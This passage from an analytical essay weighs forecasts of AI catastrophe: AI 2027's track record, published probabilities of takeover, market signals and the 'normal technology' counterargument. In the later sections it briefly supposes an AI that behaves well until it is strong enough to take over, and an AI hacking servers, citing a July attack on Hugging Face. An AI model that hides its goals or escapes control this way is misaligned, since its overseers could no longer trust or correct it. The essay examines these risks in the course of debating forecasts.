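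Marcus had expected the scenario to be off by much more. In 2025 he thought there was only a small chance that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of the year, and he expected the scenario to be wrong about general intelligence by years, if not decades. He was probably right about the end of 2025. But according to Anthropic, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research work under human supervision by August 2026, so this step seems to have come months late. He was also right that a late first step delays everything after it, though a delay of a few months doesn't make the rest of the scenario much less likely.

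Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, has a longer record. In 2021 he published a forecast of AI up to 2026, which a review of *AI 2027* in Inference Magazine calls "shockingly accurate". This is a good reason to take his views on AI progress seriously.

The predictions in *AI 2027* that anyone can grade so far mostly concern how capable AI is, how much it costs and who uses it. Their accuracy is a much weaker reason to believe the later parts, which concern secret goals, a committee's vote, an arms race and an attack. A person can be good at forecasting test scores without being good at forecasting any of those.

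A correct prediction also supports a view over its rivals only if the outcome was less likely under the rival views. Suppose one forecaster expects an AI takeover, another expects rapid progress that stays under human control, and both gave an 80% chance that AI would be writing most of the code at leading companies by 2026. If this happens, it doesn't help us tell which of them is right. But if a third forecaster gave it 20%, the evidence favours each of the other two over her by four to one. Similarly, the accuracy of *AI 2027* so far counts against people who expected AI to stall, but does little to settle the argument between people who all expected it to speed up.

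### The probabilities people have given

People often quote a probability of AI catastrophe without specifying the event, the period or the conditions. The table lists some of the best-known figures.

| Source | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median superforecaster), 3% (median AI expert) |
| Christiano, April 2023 | AI takeover in which many or most people die | Not stated | 10–20% |
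| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Next 100 years | 5% (median) |
| Hinton, December 2024 | AI causes human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Christiano's lecture, November 2026 | AI takeover, if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | Not stated | About 50% |
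| Christiano's podcast interview, November 2026 | Loss of control | One year | Closer to 10% than to 1% |

Christiano's figures differ mostly because they address different questions. In Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023), his 10–20% covers only takeovers in which many or most people die. He also mentioned perhaps a 50-50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level, which is a broader event and would start from a later date.

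The September figures come from a footnote to Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. A steady 4% a year would add up to 11.5% over three years, so his 15% implies a risk of nearly 6% in each of the second and third years. He describes the numbers as expressions of his subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

Two months later he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. That may not be a big increase, since 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% when measured in multiples. But he had become more worried about at least one part of the argument. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he had raised his estimate of the probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two-thirds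 in two months, though he had low confidence in the data.

His views on timing have changed much more. In 2023 he told Patel there was a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040, which the podcast called "relatively modest timelines". By November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. Half of that is about 17%, which is consistent with his remark that the one-year risk would be significantly above 10% if developers pressed ahead.

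Christiano also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Cancer causes a little over a quarter of deaths in Canada, where he was speaking. For AI to overtake cancer, each listener's lifetime chance of dying in an AI accident would have to be at least about a fifth. That probability is less extreme than the claim sounds, but still far above the median in either expert survey.

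Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gave his estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity on 9 September, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in protest. The estimate covers the ten years to 2036. The summary at the top of L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", which is less than half as long, but the article itself gives it correctly.

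Geoffrey Hinton's estimate dates from December 2024 and covers thirty years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026). Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that he also called a 10% risk over ten years not unreasonable, while Marcus saw no credible scenario for extinction in the near term. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang dismissed a 10% figure from Hinton as "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). Christiano would presumably agree that the number isn't scientific, but a confident estimate of 0% has no better scientific basis.

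These people also influence each other, so we shouldn't count their views as independent evidence. Hinton said in November that he used to scare people by talking about ten years, until he heard Christiano talk about 18 months. He then went to brief the leaders of the EU countries.

#### Surveys and expert reports

Surveys reach more people but have their own problems. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others for the probability that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI, and the median was 10%, although this is just one way the first event could happen. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since different people answered each question, but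 it looks a lot like the mistake people make in the Linda problem.

The tournament in the table, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on questions about the next year or two. After months of debate, the two groups' estimates still differed by a factor of about eight. The superforecasters' record is a reason to listen to them, but it doesn't include questions about unprecedented events decades away.

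The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives no probability for loss of control and describes wide disagreement among experts. This is probably the most honest answer for a document that has to represent many governments and researchers, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend on prevention.

#### Incentives

Some sceptics suspect that people who give high probabilities benefit from doing so. Marcus argues that stories like *AI 2027* work as marketing for AI companies because they make the technology seem powerful and close. According to Infobae, Gizmodo noted that urgency helps some safety organisations raise money, but added that it would be cynical to treat this as the whole explanation.

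Incentives can also push the other way. Commenters on Christiano's statement argued that he had probably softened its wording because he was about to become a director of OpenAI's non-profit. We can't judge how likely a takeover is by who gains from talking about it. Letting outsiders see the evidence would help more, but Christiano complains that the companies hold the most important information.

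### What market prices suggest

Someone who distrusts both experts and surveys might look at how people invest. Shapira reports that the economist Tyler Cowen argues people who expect doom should buy puts, contracts that pay out when share prices fall. If a catastrophe were likely and investors knew it, prices should already reflect it.

A put option pays only if prices fall while the exchange is open, the seller can pay and the buyer is alive to spend the money. Those conditions could hold in a takeover with a long, visible crisis, but if people notice the takeover only in its last few days, the put won't pay out in time to be useful. Share prices are therefore less informative about fast takeover than about any other kind of disaster.

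Share prices also mix the danger of AI with its profits. A simple formula values a share at

price ÷ annual earnings = 1/(r + h − g)

where r is the return investors require, h is the yearly chance that everything is lost and g is the growth of profits. With r at 7%, no risk of doom and growth of 2%, shares are worth 20 times earnings. With a 10% chance of doom each year and growth of 12%, they are also worth 20 times earnings. Shapira answers Cowen with a valuation of this general kind, which assumes doom and still arrives at the market's actual price of about 20 times expected earnings.

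Interest rates are better evidence, because doom and a boom both push them up. People who expect to be dead in ten years have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be far richer. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in 2023, and concluded that markets expected neither outcome soon. A standard approximation is

real interest rate ≈ impatience + growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

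If impatience adds half a percentage point and growth adds one and a half, the interest rate is 2%, roughly what ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid in 2025. Economic growth of 20% a year would push the rate above 20%. Shapira labelled that part of his discussion "Where Cowen Has Me", which suggests he finds this argument harder to answer.

Still, a short period of danger would barely show in interest rates. Suppose investors expected a 5% chance of extinction in each of the next three years and none after that. Averaged over ten years, this would add 1.5 percentage points to the interest rate. If people who believed this held only a tenth of the money in the market, the effect would be about 0.15 points, too small to distinguish from the effects of changes in inflation or government borrowing. The formula also covers only extinction, and people who expected to survive a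 takeover might save more, not less.

Markets are good at combining information that traders have and can profit from. But few traders know what goes on inside AI companies, and none has yet had the chance to profit from correctly predicting that humans would lose control. Low interest rates are decent evidence that investors as a group don't expect AI to transform the economy within a few years, but much weaker evidence that it won't.

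### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-known alternative to the *AI 2027* view. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt those products. The speed of adoption depends on how quickly organisations can retrain staff, rewrite rules and find out what goes wrong.

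Electricity is their main example. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1920 electric motors still supplied only about half the power in American factories. Owners had built their factories around a central steam engine, and they gained little from electricity until they rearranged the whole building.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, since even a very capable AI can do only what people let it do. People usually want to see a system work reliably in minor roles before they give it important ones, so many of a dangerous system's faults should appear while it can still do little harm. They expect better monitoring, security and backup plans to protect people from most of what could go wrong, including misuse.

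Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* replies that AI can organise its own adoption. Companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they had to hire specialists and buy new software. A sufficiently capable AI could do the specialists' work itself, starting the day after the company signed a contract, and could even plan how to train the staff. The post treats regulation as a very strong counterargument, since an AI can't simply do the regulator's job.

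Evidence from 2026 partly supports both views. According to Infobae, Christiano cited a test of real freelance jobs, each taking about ten hours, on which the share of AI work that was acceptable rose from under 2% to around 40% in a year. That is much faster than normal technologies progress, though the test measures what AI can do, not how many clients use it. The Pentagon's AI platform also spread quickly. But hardly any of the British financial firms in the Bank of England's survey had given an agent broad autonomy, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

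Their argument works best against takeovers in which people first put AI in charge of factories, banks and armies. If this takes decades, people will have decades to notice problems, unless AI learns to behave well until it has enough power to take over. The argument does less to rule out a takeover that begins inside an AI company. An AI that hacks into servers doesn't have to wait for their owners to adopt it, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed. Such an AI would still need physical force eventually, and slow adoption would leave it with fewer robots and automated weapons to seize.

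The two camps agree more about the effects of much stronger AI than their titles suggest. In a joint article in Asterisk magazine in late 2025, members of both camps agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a much stronger form of general AI, and that such a system would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next few years. They mainly disagree about whether anyone will build it soon.
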